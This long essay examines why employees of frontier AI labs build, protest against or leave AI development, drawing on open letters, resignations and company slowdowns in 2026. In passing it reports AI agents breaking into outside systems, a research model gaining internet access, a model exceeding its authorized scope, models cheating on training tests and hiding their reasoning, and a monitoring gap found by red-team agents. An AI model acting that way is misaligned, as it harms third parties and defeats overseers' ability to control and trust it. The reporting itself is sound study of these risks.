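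A strike like this would test how replaceable the staff are, because Google couldn't quickly replace hundreds of researchers who stopped improving its main model together. The union drive therefore challenges individual employees who justify their work by saying that someone else would do it if they didn't. It is a weaker challenge to a company that makes the same argument, because the Pentagon would still have OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon if Google dropped its military work.

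### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier*. It warned of "a real risk" that AI could soon advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. The employees wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research.

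A copy of the list made that day has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By August 2 there were 1,324, according to Willison. Many were very senior, including Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. As thezvi noted, xAI was conspicuously absent.

Only a small share of each company's employees signed. A rough count based on LinkedIn profiles, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. More than 90% of OpenAI's staff had signed the 2023 letter to bring Altman back. The two OpenAI figures aren't directly comparable, because the company was far smaller in 2023 and its survival was in doubt that weekend, but the earlier letter shows that its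 staff can sign in large numbers when they feel personally affected.

The signatories accepted the argument that no company can safely slow down alone, and asked the government to solve that problem. That is reasonable. In the two-company example, a law that fined whichever company sped up alone could reduce its reward for doing so from 4 to below 3. Each company would then do better by being cautious, as long as the other was cautious too.

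The signatories wanted the option of a slowdown but did not ask for one now, and they agreed on little else. Among the 70 comments posted on the first day, Danny Sawyer of Google wrote that pacing AI development could do more harm than good without proper care. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, called building AI smarter than people without knowing how to control it "an insane and suicidal thing to do".

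Very few commenters criticized their own employer. One who did, Swante Scholz of Google, wrote that he worried his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that AI models were doing more of his team's work every month and that a rapid acceleration "might be dangerous for society". He concluded that it would be prudent to be able to slow down.

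### Can a company endorse a challenge to itself?

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Meta declined to comment and Google didn't immediately reply. Altman also said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

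That gives some reason to dismiss the statement. A company that helps write its employees' demands is unlikely to include one it would hate to meet, and this demand was addressed to somebody else. The statement may even have strengthened the companies' defence, because an executive who says that no lab can slow down alone can now cite more than a thousand employees who agree. An engineer could sign it and go back to training models the next day, feeling that she had done her part.

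Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, thought the wording was too soft. He objected to the opening line, that AI could help create a dramatically better future but that this was "not guaranteed". He wrote that experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilization is 2–20% or more than 90%, and that a bridge would close at once if engineers disagreed about it in that way. He also suspected that the phrase "emerging risks" would make the public think of hacking incidents, while many signatories meant the end of humanity.

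thezvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it, because a blunter text would have lost many signatures. Support from the companies can also be useful to their critics. OpenAI conceded in its endorsement that the world may one day need to limit the pace of AI, and it will find it harder to lobby against a law that does so. And the race is a good excuse only while nobody can coordinate. If governments did build the tools that the signatories asked for, a company that opposed using them could no longer say that it had no choice.

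The signatures also show employees what colleagues at rival companies think. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at the various labs, and in China and the United States, can see that the others want to slow down too. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names. They may have had private reasons, but that is a high proportion for a statement that two of the largest employers supported.

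On balance, *Pacing the Frontier* challenged the companies' freedom to set their own pace later, but hardly challenged what they were doing in July. Nobody who signed it promised to do anything if the companies or the government ignored it. By contrast, the staff who brought Altman back to OpenAI in 2023 were ready to leave, and some of those who ended Google's part in Maven did leave. Two successes are too few to establish a rule, and Microsoft's offer of jobs made the OpenAI staff's threat unusually easy to make.

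John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, went slightly further in his comment and asked the labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government became involved. The loss figures that OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic later published were a first step toward such coordination.

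## What did people who resigned say was wrong?

Since 2024, several people have left frontier labs and explained in public what they thought was wrong. Most accused one company of failing to live up to its own justification, which left open that a more careful company could be justified in building the same technology. Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September 2026, went further and objected to the race to build the technology.

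### Did OpenAI put safety first?

Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. In posts on X, he complained about "shiny products" and wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for some time, until the disagreement reached a breaking point. He wanted much more of OpenAI's effort to go into security, monitoring and preparation for the next generations of models. He wrote that OpenAI had to become a "safety-first AGI company", but didn't ask it to stop, and he told his remaining colleagues that he was counting on them. Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

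Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, had left the month before. CoinGeek quotes his reason as "losing confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". He refused to sign the exit agreement that banned criticism of the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later said it wouldn't take the shares. His refusal is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right about OpenAI.

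David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit in October 2026 for a similar reason. In a passage Zvi quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he admitted that resignations like his had become "something of a cliché". He argued that the companies' culture was a deeper problem than specific rules or laws. According to Zvi, Robinson isn't very worried about extinction, so readers who find that danger far-fetched can still take his complaint seriously.

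Of these accusations against OpenAI, Leike's has the best support, because other people also reported that his team didn't get the computing power the company had promised. Kokotajlo's is harder to check because he was predicting how the company would behave once AI became much more powerful.

### Sharma's unnamed pressures

Mrinank Sharma led the research team at Anthropic that develops safeguards against misuse of its models. His last day was February 9, 2026. Most of his resignation letter, which he reprinted in his blog post *Why I Left Anthropic*, is friendly. He praised his colleagues' kindness, brilliance and willingness to make difficult decisions. He was proud of putting defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism into use and of writing one of the first AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

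His criticism takes up about two sentences. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is "to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself, in Anthropic and in society at large. People at the company, he said, "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He didn't name a decision, a product or an executive, or say where the pressures came from. In a footnote, he said he had written more about this in two internal documents but couldn't share them because of confidentiality agreements.

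He said he had noticed the difficulty throughout his two years at Anthropic, but he didn't say it was getting worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* took him to be suggesting that the company had drifted away from its founding principles, which he may have thought but didn't write. He also wrote that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one, and that he hoped to study poetry. Gizmodo asked Anthropic about his departure and received no response before it published.

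Sharma was senior enough to know the pressures the company faced, so his letter is some evidence that the company's values don't reliably govern its decisions. But he gave no example, so outsiders can't tell whether he meant a dangerous compromise or the ordinary frustrations of working in a fast-growing company.

### Hitzig and the advertisements

Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week, after two years as a researcher. CNN (2026) described her as one of a wave of staff who warned the public as they left, while both companies were heading towards stock market listings.

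Hitzig was much more specific than Sharma. She explained her resignation in a New York Times essay just as OpenAI began to test advertisements in ChatGPT. She was concerned that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had nothing to sell them. She accepted that AI is expensive to run and didn't think advertising was wrong in itself. OpenAI had promised that advertisements would not influence the chatbot's answers. Hitzig expected the first ones to follow the company's rules, but she thought that dependence on advertising revenue would give OpenAI a growing reason to relax them. She compared this with Facebook, whose early promises about users' control of their data had weakened over time.

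Hitzig disputed the claim that OpenAI's business model was compatible with its mission. OpenAI could reply that advertisements pay for free access, which helps AI benefit everyone. Hitzig considered the choice between advertisements and losing free access a false one, and proposed other ways to pay, such as having businesses that profit from AI subsidize everyone else's access. OpenAI could have followed her advice and kept training more powerful models as before.

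### Coxon's objection to the race

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. His job was to make models more capable, whereas Leike and Sharma had worked on making them safer.

On September 8, 2026, Coxon announced his resignation in seven posts on X. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said that people who build AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives and senior researchers who choose their words to sound sensible in the press express fear in private.

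He then explained why they build it anyway, giving a different reason for each company. At OpenAI, he wrote, many people "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said people at Anthropic understand the stakes well but think nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they must get there first despite the risk. Coxon meant this as a criticism too, because in his view Anthropic's staff had turned their understanding of the danger into a reason to hurry.

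Coxon called joining this race a "hubristic gamble" that a private company had no right to launch. He argued that trying to solve alignment at top speed would require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available", and he thought there might well be better ones. In his view, the Hugging Face attack had made pacing agreements between American companies more realistic, though preventing a global race might take something as drastic as a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities. He ended by asking researchers at the labs whether they should quietly keep working because "it's happening anyway", which is the weak form of the replaceability claim.

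In an interview the next day, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. But he feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He also said there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help justify pushing ahead.

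Coxon can call Anthropic irresponsible without contradicting himself, despite having seen no compromise on safety, if he considers it irresponsible to take part in the race at all. Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reports that he regarded Anthropic's efforts as sincere, but thought no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people without government intervention or a joint slowdown. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* similarly reports that he called the safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but never fake.

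His remark about paranoia supports what Zarkesh wrote more than two months later about distrust inside Anthropic. The two men worked there at the same time and may have influenced each other, so their accounts are somewhat weaker evidence than two independent ones would be. Four months is also a short time to judge a company, and KEYT describes Coxon as relatively junior.

The critic Gary Marcus, quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, thought that Coxon exaggerated what AI was likely to do soon but gave a plausible first-hand account of how people at the two labs think. That seems fair, because working in pretraining puts a researcher in a good position to hear what colleagues believe but doesn't enable anyone to predict when the world will end.

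### His shares

Anthropic's staff have to stay for six months before their first shares vest, and Coxon left after four. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This is a good reason to doubt that his warning was advertising for Anthropic, but he still owned shares in OpenAI.

In November, the Stanford political scientist Robert Reich asked Coxon why he hadn't given up his shares. "I like money, bro. I agree, it's blood money," Coxon replied, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He conceded that he would have more moral authority without the shares, and said he would donate the money if he thought it would change anything.

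That last reason resembles the excuse he had urged lab researchers to reject in September. Keeping his shares made little difference to OpenAI, just as one engineer's decision to stay makes little difference to the race. He evidently reconsidered soon afterwards and pledged to donate his equity, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted on November 19.

The slowdown he wants would probably reduce the value of his shares, so owning them does little to discredit his warning. But he is a good example of how hard it is to give up the rewards of work one has come to think is wrong, even after leaving it.

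He also told Reich that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave. He thought he might have achieved more "by staying and doing safety research", and he didn't rule out going back.

### The colleagues who agreed with him

Coxon's posts received 169 million views within five days, about 28 times as many as Leike's resignation, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). They drew attention partly because people who still worked at Anthropic confirmed some of what Coxon had written.

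Evan Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic whose job, according to the LinkedIn profile quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, includes showing how the company's alignment strategies could fail. He wrote on X, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. He considered the risk from present models low, but he worried about AI that improves itself until it far surpasses people.

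Some coverage reported Hubinger's estimate as a 10% chance "this decade", or by about 2030. He wrote "within the next decade", so his period runs to about 2036. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave the same figure, 10%, for the chance of extinction or something similarly severe from people losing control of AI. That question had no ten-year limit, so Hubinger's estimate is more alarming.

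Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI systems, gave a longer reply and stressed that he was speaking only for himself. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly in the next few years, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. He also wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that can "nudge" them towards better behaviour.

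According to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), Marks also gave two reasons why developers continue: commercial incentives and their belief that they are racing against less responsible rivals. Companies usually give the second reason, but most official explanations omit the first. An employee who admits the commercial motive is more believable when he then defends his own decision to stay.

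Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* cautioned that warnings this vague are impossible to validate. The replies are still strong evidence for Coxon's claim that people at Anthropic sincerely hold these beliefs, but they don't support everything else he wrote. Hubinger said that Anthropic was trying its best, which is hard to reconcile with Coxon's view that it was acting irresponsibly.

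Dario Amodei also said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But according to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, by Nate Soares (posting as So8res, 2026), Amodei changed the subject when the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei instead insisted that Coxon hadn't mainly been expressing concerns about Anthropic, a reading Coxon rejected almost immediately. Amodei did say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high", which few people would take to mean more than 10%.

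### The case for staying

Hubinger and Marks share most of Coxon's beliefs about the danger but still work at Anthropic. Marks says he stays because he hopes his safety research will reduce the chance of extinction-level outcomes.

Hubinger's essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* helps explain his reasons. He thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned, and he would expect developers to manage if they only ever had to train away misbehaviour that is easy to detect. But he worries that the problem may become much harder as models become more capable. On this view, now is a good time to do safety research, because the models are advanced enough to be worth studying but not yet very dangerous, and nobody has a plan for what comes next. If the researchers who understand this best resigned, Anthropic would still face the same problem with fewer people working on it.

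A very small contribution could be enough to justify staying. If the chance of extinction is 10% and a researcher reduces it by one part in a thousand, the chance falls by 0.01 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 800,000 lives on average, which few other jobs can match. But a researcher who helped the company move faster, and so raised the risk by the same amount, would cause 800,000 deaths on average. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on whether the person reduces or increases the risk, which is very difficult to know when the effects are this small.

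Safety researchers such as Hubinger and Marks have a better claim to be reducing the danger than Coxon had, because pretraining research directly speeds up the race. They can therefore be right to stay even if Coxon was right to leave. Coxon's doubts in November support this distinction, because the alternative he had in mind was safety research, not a return to pretraining.

Soares raises a different objection, aimed more at the leaders than at researchers. He says he isn't sure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because one can do it more safely than the competition. But he thinks anyone who takes on this responsibility has an even greater one to do everything possible to change the circumstances that make it necessary. By that standard, agreeing with Coxon in public was only a start. Marks wrote that many staff "desperately want to slow down", and if they do, they can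 press their own leaders to do so.

Coxon thinks such pressure already has some effect. He told Reich that the labs pay lip service to slowing down because they want to prevent a mass exodus of employees. If so, worried employees have some power while they might still leave, and each gives it up by leaving. But a threat that nobody carries out will eventually stop working, so those who stay may owe some of their influence to those who have left.

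### Unnamed critics inside

On November 24, 2026, Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be safely released. The article is based on more than two dozen unnamed sources.

People who resigned described disagreements among insiders about whether the models can be made safe and what to do if they can't. Some think researchers can fix the problems. Others want to keep future models inside the companies. A third group thinks the companies should stop training new models, which is a bigger demand than any in the staff's main open letters.

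The sources gave technical reasons for their fear. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating on them. Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the sources said the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or give a misleading version of it.

Keeping a model inside the company would not necessarily make it safer. Unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face attack, and a model that never reaches the public can still help build its successor. In reply, an Anthropic spokesperson likewise told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

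Readers can't check who the sources are, what jobs they do or how many work at each company. Mills describes them as familiar with the internal debates and says that some are outside the companies. Even if all two dozen were employees, they would be well under 1% of the staff, so the article can show that these disagreements exist but not how many employees hold each view. The sources may have good reasons to stay anonymous, since OpenAI had fired three safety researchers the previous month after a dispute about what they told outsiders.

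Several of the employees also told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are, but Marks had said in September that concern rises with seniority. Executives may worry about extinction in general but know less than their researchers about the latest test results, or staff may judge them by what they do. Either Marks or the unnamed employees may also be wrong about what executives think.

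### Where leavers go

Amodei left OpenAI because of safety concerns, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Distances Itself From Trump Administration*, and went on to run one of its main competitors. The table shows what twelve prominent people did after leaving frontier labs. Not all of them left in protest. Ilya Sutskever, for example, didn't publicly criticize OpenAI when he resigned.

| Person | Left | What came next | Kind of destination |
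|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | OpenAI, 2020 | Co-founded Anthropic | New lab |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, 2021 | Founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit | Outside research or policy |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google, 2023 | Warned the public about AI | Outside research or policy |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, 2024 | Founded the AI Futures Project | Outside research or policy |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI, 2024 | Co-founded Safe Superintelligence | New lab |
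| Jan Leike | OpenAI, 2024 | Joined Anthropic | Another frontier lab |
| John Schulman | OpenAI, 2024 | Joined Anthropic, then Thinking Machines | Another frontier lab, then a new one |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, 2024 | Founded an institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies | Outside research or policy |
| Steven Adler | OpenAI, 2024 | Wrote independently about AI safety | Outside research or policy |
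| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, 2026 | Planned to write and study poetry | Out of the field |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, 2026 | Academic research at Harvard | Outside research or policy |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, 2026 | Said he was leaving the industry, but may return | Out of the field |

Four of the twelve went on to build AI elsewhere, and all four had resigned from OpenAI. The twelve are famous cases, so the proportions don't show what people who resign usually do.

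Someone who moves to a rival can keep most of their justification. They can still believe that a careful company should build frontier AI, and only have to stop believing that their old employer is one. Leike lost that belief about OpenAI and within weeks was doing similar research at Anthropic, without having to conclude that his earlier work had been a mistake. Moving can be the right decision if the new company is more careful, but it can also let someone avoid the harder question of whether any company should build frontier AI.

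These moves can make the comparison between companies more accurate over time. In a hypothetical example, 200 of the 1,000 staff at one company and 300 of the 1,000 at its rival are seriously worried about safety. If 100 of the worried staff move from the first company to the second, the worried share falls from 20% to about 11% at the first and rises from 30% to about 36% at the second. The gap grows from 10 points to about 25, though nobody has changed their mind. Staff at the second company then have better grounds for thinking their rival is less careful, partly because their own company hired the people who used to argue for caution there.

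Coxon had already worked at both companies, so he could not easily have kept his justification by moving to the other one. Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, also objected to the race. In January 2025 he called it a very risky gamble and wrote that labs that cut corners could force even a responsible lab to speed up. Someone who holds that view has no safer rival to join, but they can work on the problem from outside, like Adler, or go into something else.

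### Silent leavers and contented stayers

Thousands of people have worked at these companies, but only a few have published a reason for leaving. Others who left may have done so for more money, a shorter commute or a new idea, or because they shared Leike's or Coxon's objections but preferred not to say so. Some had signed agreements that stopped them from criticizing their former employer. Sharma did speak up, but he couldn't share the documents in which he had explained himself.

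The public record contains even less about people who are content to stay. Hubinger and Marks stayed, but they are frightened of what their industry may build. An engineer who has thought about the danger and finds the company's reasons convincing is unlikely to announce this on X, and her post would get little attention if she did. Reporters seldom seek out employees who think the danger is exaggerated. There may be many such employees if Coxon is right that many people at OpenAI haven't taken the stakes to heart. They have no need to justify building something that might kill everyone, because they don't believe it will.

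## How can a sound reason be told from a rationalization?

Employees content with their work at a frontier lab rarely explain why in public. Their leaders do, at length, and outsiders can compare what the leaders say with what the companies have done.

A rationalization is a reason people give for a conclusion they would have held without it. The reason may still be true. A smoker who says he would gain weight if he quit could be right, but if he would keep smoking after a doctor convinced him otherwise, worry about gaining weight isn't why he smokes.

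A reason that comforts someone can still be true. Anthropic's staff may sleep better for believing that their company makes a catastrophe less likely, but the likelihood depends on what developers and governments do. Sincere belief doesn't show that a reason is true, since staff at OpenAI and Anthropic can each sincerely believe that their own company is the more careful one, and they can't both be right.

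Whether a company's argument is correct is a separate question from whether it guides the company's decisions. But the safety argument assumes that the company will be careful even when that hurts its business. A company that would build at full speed whatever the argument implied probably won't be that careful, so evidence about its motives is also some evidence about the risk.

### What the psychology predicts

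Albert Bandura argued that people who do harm usually keep their moral standards but switch off their self-condemnation. He described eight ways of doing this. People can say the harm serves a worthy purpose, describe it in bland language or compare it with something worse. They can say that someone in authority decided, or that so many people took part that nobody is responsible. They can also play down the damage, dehumanize the victims or blame them.

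In 2005, Michael Osofsky, Bandura and Philip Zimbardo published a study of staff at American prisons that carry out executions. The execution teams showed the most moral disengagement, while support teams, who did the more humane parts of the work, largely rejected its justifications. If frontier labs followed the same pattern, the people who make models more capable would rely on such justifications more than safety researchers do, but nobody seems to have surveyed either group.

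The labs cite a worthy purpose, point to worse rivals, and say the technology is coming anyway, which resembles several of Bandura's eight ways of disengaging morally. But their leaders signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI, so they haven't played down the possible damage. A company that really was racing careless rivals would also mention its purpose and its rivals, so these reasons alone don't show whether a company is rationalizing. Bandura's theory predicts that people will avoid looking closely at the harm and will find a new excuse when an old one fails. Someone making an honest strategic judgement should keep examining the harm and change course if the argument fails.

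Motivated reasoning is a related tendency to search for and weigh evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that people can't believe whatever they like, because they need a case that would seem reasonable to a neutral observer. They therefore tend to scrutinize unwelcome evidence more than welcome evidence.

In the 1990s, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues had pairs of students negotiate a settlement in a lawsuit over an injury. Pairs who learned which side they were on before reading the evidence disagreed more about what was fair, and settled less often, than pairs who learned it afterwards. An engineer who accepted the case for building AI carefully before she looked for a job read the first arguments with no salary at stake, but she has read every later one as an employee.

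Motivated reasoning predicts that a company will demand more evidence for slowing down than for speeding up, which is what Zarkesh said he saw at Anthropic. An honest judge would apply the same standard to both. Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years before resigning, asks for more in *Principles for the AGI Race*. He wants rules that still give the right answer when one's own thinking is corrupt. One such rule is that nobody should impose a serious risk on others when the calculated benefits are only 1.1 times the costs. He thinks a tenfold margin might be enough if independent people have checked the calculation.

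Outsiders can't see which process produced a belief, but they can ask four questions about how a company behaves.

### Would it accept the same argument from a rival?

Saunders defines a company as racing when it does something that would otherwise be bad for other people in the belief that the world is better off if it wins. Any company can claim that the world is better off if it wins. If the argument is more than an excuse, a company should be able to imagine a rival using it correctly.

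In 2018 OpenAI promised in writing to stop competing with a careful rival and to help it, accepting that the argument might one day favour somebody else. Its 2026 principles no longer contain the promise. Elon Musk did worse on this test. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all labs for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, and he set up xAI the same month.

Anthropic's record is harder to interpret. The laws that Dario Amodei proposes would bind his own company too, which is in its favour. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals when Amodei called for a slowdown. A slowdown tends to keep companies in their current positions, so it is harder to accept for a company that hopes to catch up. No leading lab agreed to the six-month pause proposed in 2023, when OpenAI was ahead.

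Amodei also insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first. A Chinese developer could point to the attack on Hugging Face and reply that American companies must not build it first either. Anthropic can reject that argument without a double standard only to the extent that it fears dictatorship rather than carelessness. Saunders shares the fear of an authoritarian state but is more afraid that both sides will escalate and cut corners on safety.

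### Did it say in advance what would change its mind?

The physicist Joseph Rotblat worked on the atomic bomb because he feared Hitler would get one, and resigned once it was clear that Hitler would not. His departure is strong evidence that his stated reason was his real one. Most of his colleagues stayed, though some may have had other reasons, such as ending the war with Japan.

Saunders treats Rotblat as a model and wants companies to write down the conditions under which they would leave the race. One condition might be a lead so large that there is no need to hurry, and another that the rival has become more trustworthy. He thinks a lab could leave the race without sending its staff home, by working to make its existing models reliable instead of trying to make models more intelligent. He also wants companies to keep checking how close the race is, because they may otherwise keep racing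 when no rival is close.

Amodei promised to stop if AI can't be built safely but, as thezvi complained, didn't explain how Anthropic would find that out. OpenAI wrote in its November essay that it would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make this commitment. It didn't say what evidence would show that control was at risk. Each company could keep going for years without breaking its promise, because it would decide for itself whether the condition had been met.

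OpenAI's preparedness framework is more definite. It sorts models by the danger they pose, and its highest level, Critical, includes a model that could find and use flaws in all software. Saunders recalls that the first draft didn't say whether OpenAI would release a Critical model, and that a senior executive asked staff whether they couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues objected. OpenAI then promised not to release models at the two highest levels unless it could reduce the risk, though the chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers.

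In August 2026 OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), this was one of two reasons for a pause in training. A threshold that OpenAI had set years earlier therefore influenced its decision to pause. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September. Whether it also kept its promise about releases depends on how much its safeguards had reduced the danger.

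Amodei has also changed his mind, as someone who follows the evidence would. In September he wrote that over the past few months he had become convinced that investing in safety was not enough and that capabilities had to advance more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer.

### Did it keep its commitments when they became expensive?

Anthropic lost government business by refusing the Pentagon's demand to remove its limits on military use. But it also dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards weren't ready, and OpenAI reportedly never gave its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised.

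A smaller case shows how a company can drop a commitment before keeping it requires any sacrifice. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth of its AI Safety Levels by the time it had a model that needed the third. The definition would include "warning sign evaluations", tests to show that a model was getting close to the fourth level. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model with third-level protections, without having published those tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. The company added that its current policy does set capability thresholds for the fourth level, which is true but less than it had promised. It left the dropped promise out of its main list of changes, although a linked document showing the edits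 included it.

A company has good reason to revise rules it wrote for a technology nobody understood well, so the pattern of its revisions is more informative than their number. If it revises the rules because it has learned something, some revisions should make them more demanding just as they begin to apply, whereas a company trying to escape its rules would mostly make them less demanding at that point. Anthropic has made changes of both kinds, but the largest removed its most demanding promise.

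### What did the slowdowns of 2026 cost?

A company that uses safety as cover will still take precautions that are good for its business. Sacrifices that its justification didn't require are better evidence that its concern for safety is real. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work five times between August and November 2026.

| When | What the company did | What came before it | Known cost |
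|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run until August 28 | The attack on Hugging Face and the evidence about Astra | "Significant costs and delays"; no sum given |
| August | Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside cyber evaluations | Its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests | No sum given |
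| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited access to the internet | "A real competitive cost"; no sum given |
| Late September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope | Lost sales; no sum given |
| November 30 | Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks to its next pretraining run | No incident, according to Amodei | Part of its lead; over 100 technical staff moved to safety and security |

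OpenAI said in August that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. It also began to monitor far more of its models' tool use, which adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored work needs. It expects staff to pause a suspicious activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Reports differ on the date of the model's escape that set off the September pause. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives September 2, but other accounts give September 20. The later date fits better with ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, since training resumed on October 1.

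OpenAI used those 11 days to test its research systems by having teams of AI agents try to break out of them. The agents reached the live internet and found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web uses. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, also reported weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the problems that affected its working safeguards. The two organizations hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

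The companies' training pauses show that they can stop, but reveal little about why they build AI. Both of OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's pause in August followed incidents. Almost any company whose product had broken into someone else's systems would stop to fix the problem, if only to avoid lawsuits and another scandal.

The shelved release is somewhat better evidence because it followed a test rather than an attack. But it also made commercial sense, because customers don't want a model that exceeds its instructions. In Expansión's *Queremos asegurarnos de que sea seguro* (2026), OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, described the problem as a balance between staying within the scope of a task and not neglecting the task when the model meets an obstacle. A model that strikes this balance is a good product as well as a safe one.

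Anthropic's November delay is the most informative of the five. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the reassigned employees came from the pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams, which push the frontier forward. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that the company had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed full internal use of one. If that pause lasts, it could cost more than the training delay, which leaves the current products on sale.

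A pause is stronger evidence that safety guides a company when it doesn't follow an incident, as an invented example shows. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is really guided by safety rather than using it as cover. After an incident, a company guided by safety would pause 95% of the time, and one using safety as cover would pause 80% of the time, so a pause would raise the observer's estimate only to 54%. Without an incident, those figures might be 60% and 20%, and a pause would raise the estimate to 75%.

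But a company can be under pressure without an incident. Anthropic announced its delay a few weeks after METR's report on how fast it was developing AI, and 11 days after its stock market debut, which raised $81 billion. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The rise suggests that investors didn't see the delay as a serious loss, though it doesn't show that they liked it, because many things move a new stock. A cynical company might also choose a delay that costs its shareholders little.

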